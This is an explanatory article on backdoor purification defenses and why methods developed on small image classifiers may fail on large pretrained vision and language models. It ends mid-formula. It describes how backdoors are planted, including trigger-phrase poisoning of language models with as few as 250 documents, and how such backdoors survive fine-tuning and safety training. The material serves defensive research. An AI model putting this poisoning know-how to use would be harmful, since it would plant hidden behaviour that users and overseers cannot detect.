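# Why backdoor purification that works on small image classifiers often fails on large pretrained models

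## Backdoors, purification and how success is measured

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model performs normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by adding altered examples to the training data or by changing the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of a finished model. Backdoor purification is a family of defenses that edit a suspect model's weights until the trigger stops working. Researchers developed most of these methods on small image classifiers. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 defense papers in *SoK* and found that over 73% of the defenses were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of photographs. Many purification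 methods do much worse on the far larger models that people now download and adapt.

The classic image example uses traffic signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto copies of stop-sign training photographs, labelled the copies "speed limit" and trained a sign detector on the originals and copies together. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered copies. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

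Language models can be backdoored in much the same way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) wrote documents that consist of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A model trained on enough of these documents produces gibberish whenever the phrase appears and writes normally otherwise. For models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not.

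The target output is the response the attacker wants, which is "speed limit" in one case and gibberish in the other. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, $M/N$ for $M$ altered examples out of $N$. A 1% rate on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, means 500 altered images. The rate can be misleading for language models. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens of their smallest model and 0.00016% of those of their largest, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

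### What purification is, and what it is not

Purification means changing the weights of a trained, suspect model to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, describe the usual situation: the defender has downloaded a model from an untrusted party, knows nothing about its training data, and has a small set of clean examples, called the trusted data. Wu and Wang used 500 images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The defender wants to remove the backdoor while keeping ordinary performance intact. Either goal is trivial without the other. For example, setting every weight to zero removes the backdoor but also makes the model useless.

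Purification differs from filtering the training data, which happens before the model is trained and can't help someone who receives only the finished weights. It also differs from detection, which determines whether a model has a backdoor but leaves the weights unchanged. A defender can purify a model as a precaution, without first checking for a backdoor, but the model then loses performance even if it was clean.

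Researchers use "purification" for cleaning inputs as well as for repairing models. *SemPurify* (2026) restores images to break any trigger in them, without access to the model's parameters. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) looks for suspicious regions in each incoming image and masks them before classification. Either approach may protect a deployed system well, but the backdoor remains in the weights for anyone who runs the model without the filter. For language models, *Plato's Form* (2026) divides defenses into detection and purification, and its use of "purification" does include repairs to the model.

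### Counting success

Researchers report two numbers, one for the backdoor and one for everything else. Write $f$ for the model, $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $t$ for the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test examples that the model gets right:

$$\mathrm{CA} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) : f(x) = y\}}{\#\{(x,y)\}}$$

Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output, counted over examples whose true class $y$ is not already the target:

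$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) : y \neq t,\ f(T(x)) = t\}}{\#\{(x,y) : y \neq t\}}$$

Clean utility is the general name for performance on inputs without a trigger, and for classifiers it is just clean accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 test set makes a convenient example, with 10,000 images, 1,000 in each of ten classes. Wu and Wang attacked a small network with the BadNets method and then purified it by switching off some of its neurons. Their percentages, which are averages over five runs, translate into these counts:

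| | Before purification | After purification |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images classified correctly, of 10,000 | 9,373 | 9,020 |
| Clean accuracy | 93.73% | 90.20% |
| Triggered images assigned to the target class, of 9,000 | about 8,997 | about 40 |
| ASR | 99.97% | 0.45% |

So the defender gave up 353 correct answers on clean images to get rid of nearly 9,000 successful attacks.

The second count runs over 9,000 images because the other 1,000 belong to the target class. If the target is "airplane", a purified model that classifies a triggered airplane as "airplane" is correct, so the result shouldn't count as a successful attack. If the model got 900 of those 1,000 images right and the count included them, they would be added to the 40 from the other classes. The ASR would then be 940 in 10,000, or 9.4%, and a perfectly repaired model would look slightly backdoored. Wu and Wang leave these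 images out, as does the formula in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025). The definition in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not exclude them. With ten classes, the choice can change a low ASR by nearly ten percentage points, so it is worth checking before comparing figures from different papers.

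An ASR of zero is also unrealistic, because even a model without a backdoor makes mistakes. At 90.2% accuracy, a model misclassifies roughly 882 of 9,000 images, and if those mistakes fell evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 98 would land on the target class. Forty is below that, so the 0.45% ASR is no sign of a surviving backdoor. However, the triggered images may still be misclassified. A stop sign with a sticker could be classified as a warning sign, which is a failure for the driver even though ASR would count the purification as successful. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their original class.

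The same formula applies to language models, but successes are harder to count. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) lets the target output depend on the input, so an attack succeeds when the model's answer to $T(x)$ equals the attacker's target for $x$. Exact matching suits only some backdoors. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors and needed several kinds of detector: a language identifier for switches to French or German, a string search for fixed sentences, a check on letter case, and a sentiment classifier for cheerful or bleak text. For some of these backdoors the baseline success rate is again above zero, since a model with no backdoor will sometimes write cheerful text. For their gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues didn't count successes but measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity,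 a score for how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 already meant visible damage, and the rise in their poisoned models exceeded 200.

Clean utility for a language model is usually measured by scores on standard question sets. Bouger and colleagues used three, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Souly and colleagues added near-trigger accuracy, a test of precision that checks that a phrase resembling the trigger does not activate the backdoor.

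### The models, and how people use them

A small convolutional classifier slides little grids of weights, called filters, across an image, combines their outputs over successive layers, and chooses one class from a fixed list. ResNet-18, the usual test model, has about 11 million parameters grouped into 4,810 neurons, by Wu and Wang's count.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and lets each patch draw information from all the others through an operation called attention. ViT-B/16, a common version with patches 16 pixels wide, has roughly 86 million parameters. It is also more accurate in BackdoorBench, where it reaches 76.98% clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, compared with 57.81% for a ResNet-18 variant.

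Contrastive encoders such as CLIP have no list of classes. CLIP has an image network and a text network that each turn their input into a vector, and training places the vectors of matching images and captions close together. To classify a photograph, the user compares its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest caption. A backdoor in such a model moves the vectors of triggered images towards the vector of a caption the attacker chose.

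A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token. The models used in backdoor research mostly have between one and thirteen billion parameters. Because their output is open-ended, a backdoor's target can be a sentence, a tone, a change of language, or compliance with a request that the model would otherwise refuse.

Few users train a transformer, a contrastive encoder or a language model of this size from scratch. They download a pretrained checkpoint, the saved weights of someone else's model, and either run it as it is, keep most of it frozen and train a new output layer, or continue training all of it on their own data. The last two are forms of fine-tuning, and a backdoor can survive either. Gu and colleagues tested this on their sign detector by keeping the convolutional layers of the backdoored U.S. network and training new final layers on clean photographs of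 Swedish signs. The Swedish network got 74.9% of clean images right and 61.6% of images with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network built from a clean U.S. model. The backdoor showed up as lost accuracy because the old target label no longer existed. Abbasi and colleagues describe how classifiers built on backdoored image encoders also inherit the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) simulates a user who fine-tunes a backdoored language model on clean data from the poisoned task, then on programming and school mathematics. This is probably closer to what happens to a real checkpoint than a single round of cleaning.

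### When the backdoor went in

Some backdoors are learned during pretraining because the original training data contained poisoned examples. The model learns the trigger alongside everything else, so it never had a clean version. Other backdoors are added later, when an attacker fine-tunes a clean model on poisoned examples or edits its weights directly, then publishes the result. In this second case, the clean original is often still public, and a defender who can identify it can compare the suspect model with it. Weights from a related model that the defender believes is clean are called reference weights.

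Experiments on true pretraining backdoors are expensive and therefore rare. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch. Bouger and colleagues used GAPERON, a family of language models whose developers had put language-switching triggers into the original pretraining data. They compared it with Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, into which they inserted backdoors themselves through 50 more steps of pretraining on partly poisoned text. This continued pretraining only partly reproduces a true pretraining backdoor, because the data look like pretraining data but the model was already complete and clean before it was trained on any poisoned text.

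It is unclear whether the difference in timing makes a backdoor more durable. Souly and colleagues reasonably call the earlier evidence inconclusive. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors are more likely to persist through safety training in larger models, but they did not plant theirs during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues, also in 2024, did plant theirs during pretraining and found that gibberish backdoors persisted, but their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had seen less text than is normal for their size. Souly and colleagues planted a language-switching backdoor in a partly trained model, then continued with at least 1,700 steps of clean training. The ASR fell slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned data into the batches. They had only three such cases and did not draw a general rule from them.

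### Three claims that get confused

"Purification failed on this model" can mean that a method did not transfer to it, that its backdoor is harder to remove, or that the backdoor cannot be removed, and each claim needs different evidence.

The failure of a purification method on one network implies little about that kind of network, as Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) show in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger, trained a ResNet-18, and fine-tuned the whole network on clean images. The attack success rate (ASR) went from 100% to 99.83%. Then they gave the same backdoored network a new, random final layer, froze that layer, and retrained everything beneath it. The ASR fell to 3.18%, and clean accuracy went from 94.52% to 91.56%. Plain fine-tuning had worked well when the poisoning rate was 10% or more. A standard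 method can therefore stop working on a small network when only the poisoning rate changes, so a failure on a large transformer does not by itself show a problem specific to large transformers.

One backdoor is harder to remove than another if the same drop in ASR takes more trusted data, more computation or a greater loss of accuracy. Showing this requires a comparison that holds those three equal, preferably with more than one method. Min and colleagues' results include such a comparison. Against a label-consistent attack, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels, the method that had reached 3.18% left the ASR at 64.97%. A variant that retrained the new final layer along with the rest left it at 89.86%, compared with 16.72% against BadNets. Clean accuracy was nearly the same in both comparisons, so on this evidence the label-consistent backdoor was harder to remove, at least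 for fine-tuning methods.

To say that a backdoor cannot be removed is to say that no change to the weights within the defender's means would remove it. A single successful removal refutes that claim, which no number of failed methods can prove. Bouger and colleagues trained their backdoored models for 20 steps on ordinary text, and the backdoors stayed. They then ran another 20 steps from the same starting point, using text in which 1% of the samples contained one trigger followed by a normal continuation, and that trigger's backdoor went away. This second run doesn't count as purification because it required knowing the trigger. It does show that a short training run could reach weights without the backdoor, and that the obstacle for an ordinary defender was finding those weights. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training away the German trigger also suppressed the French one, which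 that run did not target, while the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

Results on one model and one backdoor also generalize poorly. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tracked backdoors in tool-using language models during later fine-tuning. Some were erased completely, others survived partially or fully, and some were rerouted instead of removed.

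## How the standard purification methods work and what they assume

Purification methods for classifiers retrain the suspect model on trusted data, switch off some of its neurons, or do both. Because the defender doesn't know the trigger, each method needs an indirect way to find the weights that carry the backdoor. Researchers developed these methods on small convolutional classifiers, and each relies on an assumption that may not hold for a large pretrained model.

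### Plain fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on trusted data is simply more training. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ for the trusted images and their labels, and $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The defender starts from the backdoored weights and takes small steps that lower the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

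The loss includes no triggered images, so it doesn't depend on how the model responds to the trigger. If the backdoor disappears, it does so as a side effect.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explained why fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Their networks used the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero whenever a neuron's input is negative. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean image has no influence on the loss, so its gradient is zero and training doesn't change its weights. If the backdoor sits in such dormant neurons, fine-tuning can't remove it. On a network that recognizes spoken digits, with a noise pattern as the trigger, fine-tuning reduced the ASR only from 77% to 43.5%, while clean accuracy stayed at 99%. However, on a face recognizer with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 100% to zero without reducing accuracy,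 so dormancy can't be the whole explanation.

The results of fine-tuning depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Wu and Wang fine-tuned backdoored ResNet-18 classifiers on 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 0.01, the ASR fell by 85 percentage points on average over six attacks, and clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points. At 0.02, the ASR fell by 95 points and clean accuracy by 7. Larger steps move the weights further from their backdoored values, but they also damage features that the model learned from 45,000 images and can't relearn from 500.

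Liu and colleagues pointed out that adding enough random noise to the weights before fine-tuning must erase any backdoor, because the defender is then training a new model from scratch. This is an affordable last resort for a small classifier, but people download large pretrained models because they can't afford to train their own.

### Fine-Pruning

Fine-Pruning adds a step that removes the neurons fine-tuning can't change. The defender runs the trusted data through the network and records the average output of each neuron $k$ in the last convolutional layer:

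$$\bar a_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_k(x_i)$$

The defender then removes neurons in increasing order of $\bar a_k$, measures clean accuracy after each removal, and stops when accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount (4% in the original test). Finally, the defender fine-tunes the pruned network, which recovers some of the lost accuracy.

Liu and colleagues describe three phases of pruning. The defender first removes neurons that respond to nothing, which changes neither accuracy nor ASR. The defender then removes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and the ASR collapses. In the third phase, the defender removes neurons the network needs to classify clean inputs. On their three networks, the ASR collapsed after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, so these networks had a lot of spare capacity.

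With both steps, the ASR on the speech network fell from 77% to 2%, and clean accuracy fell from 99.0% to 98.8%. The face recognizer's ASR again fell from 100% to 0%. On a traffic-sign detector, the ASR fell from 99.1% to 28.8%, but any wrong class counted as a success in that attack, which makes defense harder.

Liu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own pruning step. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its dormant neurons, and trains the rest on poisoned data, so the backdoor has to share neurons with ordinary behavior. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back with lowered biases (the constants added to their inputs), which keeps them dormant. A defender who prunes by activation removes only these decoys. On the face recognizer, pruning alone didn't lower the ASR until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning still worked there because clean inputs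 activate the shared neurons, so training can change them. The attack shows that whether a backdoor uses dormant neurons depends on how the attacker trained the network. Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks with ReLU activations and warned that they couldn't be sure the defense applied elsewhere.

Fine-Pruning does not work even on all small convolutional networks. Against the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, Wu and Wang found that Fine-Pruning with 500 trusted images reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on a ResNet-18 to 5.34%. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) used five times as many trusted images on a much narrower network, WRN-16-1, but Fine-Pruning left the ASR at 99.73%. They suspect that the narrow network's last layer has so few neurons that clean and backdoor behavior must share them. If this plausible guess is right, larger models would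 be easier to prune, all else being equal, because they have more neurons to spare.

### Neural Attention Distillation

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) is fine-tuning with a constraint on the network's intermediate layers. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on the trusted data to serve as the teacher. The defender then trains the original backdoored model, the student, on the same data, with a penalty for differing from the teacher in where its intermediate layers respond most strongly.

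A convolutional layer produces $C$ channels, each a grid of numbers with height $H$ and width $W$. Li and colleagues collapse these into a single grid by adding up the squares over the channels:

$$A(F) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} |F_c|^2$$

They call this grid an attention map, although it has nothing to do with the attention operation in a transformer. Squaring gives extra weight to the strongest responses. With $F_T$ and $F_S$ for the outputs of the same layer in teacher and student, the penalty for that layer is

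$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}} = \left\| \frac{A(F_T)}{\|A(F_T)\|_2} - \frac{A(F_S)}{\|A(F_S)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

The student minimizes its cross-entropy loss plus $\beta$ times the sum of these penalties, computed after each of the network's three groups of layers.

In the original test, the defender had 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, and trained for ten epochs (passes through the data). Across six attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes), average ASR fell from 99.04% to 7.22% and clean accuracy from 83.50% to 80.83%. Fine-tuning alone, which produces the teacher, left an average ASR of 37.36%. These results are slightly optimistic because Li and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each attack, and a real defender doesn't know which attack to tune for.

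NAD also depends on details of the training recipe. When Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran it on a backdoored GTSRB classifier in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, clean accuracy fell from 97.69% to 15.19%. They attribute the drop to the recipe's random horizontal flips, which are harmless for photographs of cats and trucks but can change the meaning of a traffic sign.

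### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that greatly increase the network's loss when perturbed. The defender multiplies each neuron's weights by $1+\delta_k$ and its bias by $1+\xi_k$, choosing every $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to maximize the loss on clean images. Wu and Wang found that backdoored networks make more errors under this perturbation than clean ones, and that most of the misclassified images are assigned to the attacker's target class, although no trigger is present. Their explanation is again that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images, with outputs near zero, but a modest increase in their weights and biases can be enough to activate them.

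ANP then gives each of the network's $K$ neurons a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^K}\Big[\alpha\, L(m\odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^K} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on the trusted data, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's mask value. The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second favors masks that keep the loss low under the worst disturbance, which leads to small mask values for the sensitive neurons. In the original test, $\epsilon$ was 0.4 and $\alpha$ was 0.2, and the defender removed every neuron whose mask value ended below 0.2. 500 images are enough because ANP learns only one mask value per neuron, and a ResNet-18 has far fewer neurons than weights.

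The purification example in the previous section, where the ASR went from 99.97% to 0.45%, came from this test. Across all six attacks, the ASR fell by an average of 96.44 points and clean accuracy by 1.47. Against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image, ANP removed 233 neurons, just under 5% of the network. The results depend on $\epsilon$, however. When Wu and Wang searched for the worst disturbance in ten steps instead of one at the same $\epsilon$, the ASR of this attack fell only to 31.34%, because so many neurons had become sensitive that the ones carrying the backdoor no longer stood out. On MobileNet-V2, a compact network, the optimization failed to converge until they halved $\epsilon$.

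Batch normalization, a standard component of convolutional networks, requires a change to the procedure. It rescales each neuron's output to a fixed mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and shift. Multiplying a neuron's weights by 1.4 has no effect because the normalization divides the factor out. Wu and Wang therefore disturb and mask the learned scale and shift instead. Their published code works only on batch-normalization layers, so Min and colleagues couldn't run it directly on a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer.

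### I-BAU

Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU) disturbs the image instead of the neurons. The defender searches for one pattern $\delta$ that does the most damage when added to every trusted image, then trains the model to classify the altered images correctly, and repeats:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The limit $C$ keeps the pattern from becoming too large. Adversarial training, a defense against deceptive inputs, has a similar objective but finds a separate pattern for each image. A backdoor trigger has to work on all images, so I-BAU finds one pattern that they all share. It doesn't require the target class, because it only searches for a pattern that makes the correct class unlikely.

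Zeng and colleagues first tried the obvious procedure of alternating between the two problems, and over 20 runs the ASR fell slowly and erratically. One cause is that the worst pattern changes whenever the weights change, and the simple procedure ignores this. Writing $H(\delta,\theta)$ for the average loss above and $\delta(\theta)$ for the pattern found at weights $\theta$, the full gradient is

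$$\nabla_\theta H + \big(\nabla\delta(\theta)\big)^{\top}\nabla_\delta H$$

The second term accounts for how the pattern changes with the weights. It would be zero if the search always found the worst pattern, but in practice the search stops before reaching it. I-BAU approximates this term, and a single round was then usually enough to bring the attack success rate below 20%.

The original test of I-BAU used a simplified VGG, a plain convolutional network, with 20% of the training images poisoned and 5,000 trusted images. Against the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 98.28% to 12.30%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.94% to 83.35%. Zeng and colleagues treat an ASR near 10% as chance on ten classes. On GTSRB, the ASR fell from 99.18% to 3.32% and clean accuracy rose from 97.69% to 99.38%. With only 100 trusted images, I-BAU reduced the ASR of a watermark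 trigger from 99.96% to 4.00%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%.

Zeng and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how often a purified network will misclassify new images that contain a trigger of limited size. The bound tightens with more trusted images. It depends on the network's width only through a logarithm, but it also includes a product of limits, one per layer, on how much that layer can stretch its input. If those limits exceed 1, the guarantee weakens rapidly as the network gets deeper. The proof covers weight matrices with fixed activation functions between them, so it doesn't apply to the attention layers of a transformer.

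I-BAU is weakest against triggers that don't resemble a small shared pattern, although Zeng and colleagues report successes against several of these. When Min and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18, it reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets patch to 2.93% at 1% poisoning. The rate was still 84.97% for faint stripes over the whole image at 5% poisoning, and 81.94% for a label-consistent attack at 0.5% poisoning.

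### Channel-Lipschitz pruning

Channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP) needs no trusted data at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, started from the observation that a trigger is a small change to the input that causes a large change in the output. The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ measures this kind of sensitivity. It is the smallest $L$ for which

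$$\|g(x)-g(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for all pairs of inputs. Computing it exactly for a channel deep inside a network is hard, but there is a simple upper bound. Let $\sigma(W)$ be the spectral norm of a weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For channel $k$ in layer $l$,

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \le \sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

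All channels in a layer share the product over earlier layers, so the defender can ignore it and compare the values of $\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$ directly. CLP removes a channel when

$$\sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big) > \mu^{(l)} + u\,s^{(l)}$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation over the layer and $u$ is a threshold, 3 for CIFAR-10. If the values followed a normal distribution, about 0.13% of them would exceed this threshold, fewer than one channel in a layer of 512. The rule therefore does almost nothing unless some channels stand far apart from the rest.

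Zheng and colleagues checked whether backdoor channels have unusually high bounds by planting their own trigger and measuring how much each channel's output changed when they added it to an image. Most of the channels that changed the most did have unusually high bounds. They then tested their method against seven attacks on a ResNet-18, with 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned. It reduced the average ASR from 98.72% to 2.81% in under three seconds on an ordinary processor, while clean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. On Tiny ImageNet, with $u$ set to 5, the ASR fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and accuracy from 63.43% to 62.39%.

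Of the older methods in the same experiments, plain fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning did worse on the harder Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though the network was the same. Plain fine-tuning left an average ASR of 36.07% on CIFAR-10 and 55.93% on Tiny ImageNet, and Fine-Pruning left 39.29% and 47.21%. ANP left around 18% on both. The defender had twice as many trusted images for Tiny ImageNet, but they were spread over 200 classes, so there were five per class instead of fifty. Some of the trouble with larger tasks may therefore come from having few trusted images per class rather than from the size of the model.

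CLP needs no data, but the defender still has to choose $u$. The best value for a VGG-16 was about 9, which didn't work on other architectures. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4 as a compromise, but a defender with no data can't check whether that range suits their model. They tested only convolutional architectures. CLP also merges each convolution and the batch normalization after it into one matrix before taking the norm.

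### Low poisoning rates and Feature Shift Tuning

Many of the good results above come from heavily poisoned models. The poisoning rate was 10% in the main CLP tests and 20% in the main I-BAU tests. Liu and colleagues added one poisoned copy of every traffic-sign image, so 50% of the training images were poisoned. Min and colleagues tested fine-tuning at lower poisoning rates, using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. They compared plain fine-tuning with linear probing, which retrains only the final layer.

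At poisoning rates of 10% and above, plain fine-tuning and linear probing both worked, and linear probing brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 5% for every attack tested while reducing accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At 5% and below, both mostly failed. Across four attacks at rates of 1% and 0.5%, the average ASR was 89.94% with no defense, about 91% after linear probing and 74.36% after plain fine-tuning. Part of fine-tuning's weakness therefore already appears in small models, and any comparison between small and large models that lets the poisoning rate vary will mix up the effects of rate and size.

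Min and colleagues explain the failure by looking at features, the vectors that the rest of the network passes to its final layer. They projected these vectors into two dimensions for a model poisoned with blended images. At a 10% poisoning rate, the triggered images formed their own cluster, far from clean images of the target class, so retraining the final layer could separate the two. At 1%, the triggered images overlapped with the target class, and no change to the final layer could separate them. Such projections can mislead, but an intervention supports the explanation. Retraining the network beneath a new, frozen final layer, as described in the previous section, left an average ASR of 15.11% over the same low-rate tests and lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points.

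Feature Shift Tuning (FST) aims for the same shift in features without the loss of accuracy. Let $\phi$ be everything below the final layer, $w$ the weights of the final layer, and $w^{\text{ori}}$ the original, compromised values of $w$. The defender replaces $w$ with random values and trains the whole network on

$$\min_{\theta,w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(w^\top\phi_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\alpha\,\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_2=\|w^{\text{ori}}\|_2$$

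The inner product $\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$ is large when the new final layer points the same way as the old one, so the second term drives them apart. The features then have to change for the model to keep classifying clean images correctly. The constraint on the norm prevents training from making the inner product arbitrarily negative just by enlarging $w$. The defender enforces it by rescaling $w$ to its original length after each step.

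With 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set as trusted data and ten epochs of training, FST reduced the average ASR from 87.81% to 0.52% over 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with all poisoning rates at 5% or below. Clean accuracy fell from 94.06% to 93.07%. In the same comparison, ANP left an average ASR of 7.90%, and an ASR of 98.17% against a label-consistent attack at a 0.5% poisoning rate. FST also worked on a pretrained Swin transformer, but only after Min and colleagues cut $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.001 and the learning rate by a factor of ten, and clean accuracy still fell by more than five points.

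### Where the assumptions come under strain

All of these methods except CLP need trusted data, and the papers tend to measure it as a share of the training set: 1% for ANP, 2% for FST on CIFAR-10, and 5% for NAD. On CIFAR-10, those shares are between 500 and 2,500 small images. OpenAI trained the contrastive encoder CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs, 5% of which would be 20 million. The developers of many language models don't publish their training data, so a defender can't take a share of it.

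The trusted data may also fail to cover everything the model does. 500 images can be enough for a ten-class classifier, but a large pretrained model can do thousands of things. A neuron that stays dormant on the trusted data may serve a task those data don't include. Fine-Pruning would remove it, and a test on similar data wouldn't show the damage.

Some of the obstacles look like engineering problems. Like batch normalization, the layer normalization in most transformers has a learned scale for each feature, and a researcher could probably adapt ANP to perturb that instead. ANP also assumes that a small set of neurons carries the backdoor. This is a more serious obstacle, because changing the code won't help if the backdoor occupies many neurons that the model also needs.

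The table lists the main assumption behind each method and a reason to doubt it for large pretrained models. These doubts are based on how the methods and models work, and only experiments on large models can show whether they matter in practice.

| Method | Assumption | Property of large pretrained models that puts it in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Training on clean data changes the weights enough to disturb the backdoor | Users keep training steps small to preserve what the model learned in pretraining, and the poisoned share of the data can be tiny |
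| Fine-Pruning | Backdoor neurons in the last convolutional layer are dormant on clean inputs | Transformers have no such layer, and most use activation functions that rarely output exactly zero |
| NAD | The defender has about 5% of the training set, and layers produce grids that show where in an image they respond | Training sets are enormous or secret, and text has no image grid |
| ANP | A few neurons are unusually sensitive, and batch-normalization layers are present | A feature may be spread over many neurons, and most transformers use layer normalization |
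| I-BAU | One small pattern, added to any input, approximates the trigger, and every input has a correct label | Text consists of separate tokens, to which a defender can't add a small pattern directly, and open-ended output has no single correct label |
| CLP | A few channels have outlying spectral norms, and each layer acts as a fixed matrix | Attention multiplies parts of the input by one another, so no single fixed matrix describes the layer |
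| FST | Labels form a small closed set, and the defender can relearn the final layer from the trusted data | A contrastive encoder has no list of classes, and a language model's final layer covers tens of thousands of tokens |

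## The same defenses on ImageNet and vision transformers

Two large comparisons have tested some of these methods on harder datasets and other architectures: BackdoorBench, the standard benchmark for backdoors in image classifiers, and the experiments that Abad and colleagues ran alongside their literature review. The most severe result is that NAD and I-BAU ruined both small convolutional networks and a transformer trained on ImageNet-1K. Because the damage was not limited to the transformer, the result is weak evidence that transformers resist purification.

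### BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defenses on four datasets and four architectures, at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. They report results for 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations, so about a quarter are missing. Some may be missing because ANP and two other pruning methods, as published, rely on batch normalization and so can't run on the transformer.

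The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. Their images are at most 64 pixels wide, and none has more than 100,000 training images. ImageNet-1K, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is not included. The architectures are a ResNet-18 variant, VGG-19, ConvNeXt-tiny (a newer convolutional network) and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

The benchmark therefore includes a transformer, but the paper has almost no information about how well defenses work on it. The overview of results covers only the ResNet-18 variant at a 5% poisoning rate, where most defenses removed the backdoor without much loss of clean accuracy. The architecture analysis compares only attacks, and only on the three convolutional networks. BadNets worked especially well on VGG-19, while attacks whose trigger varies from image to image generally did worse there. Wu and colleagues publish results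 for all the pairs on a website, but the paper's conclusions about defenses come from one small network.

Even on that network, the dataset made a difference. Wu and colleagues summarize each result with a defense effectiveness rating,

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ACC}}) + 1}{2}$$

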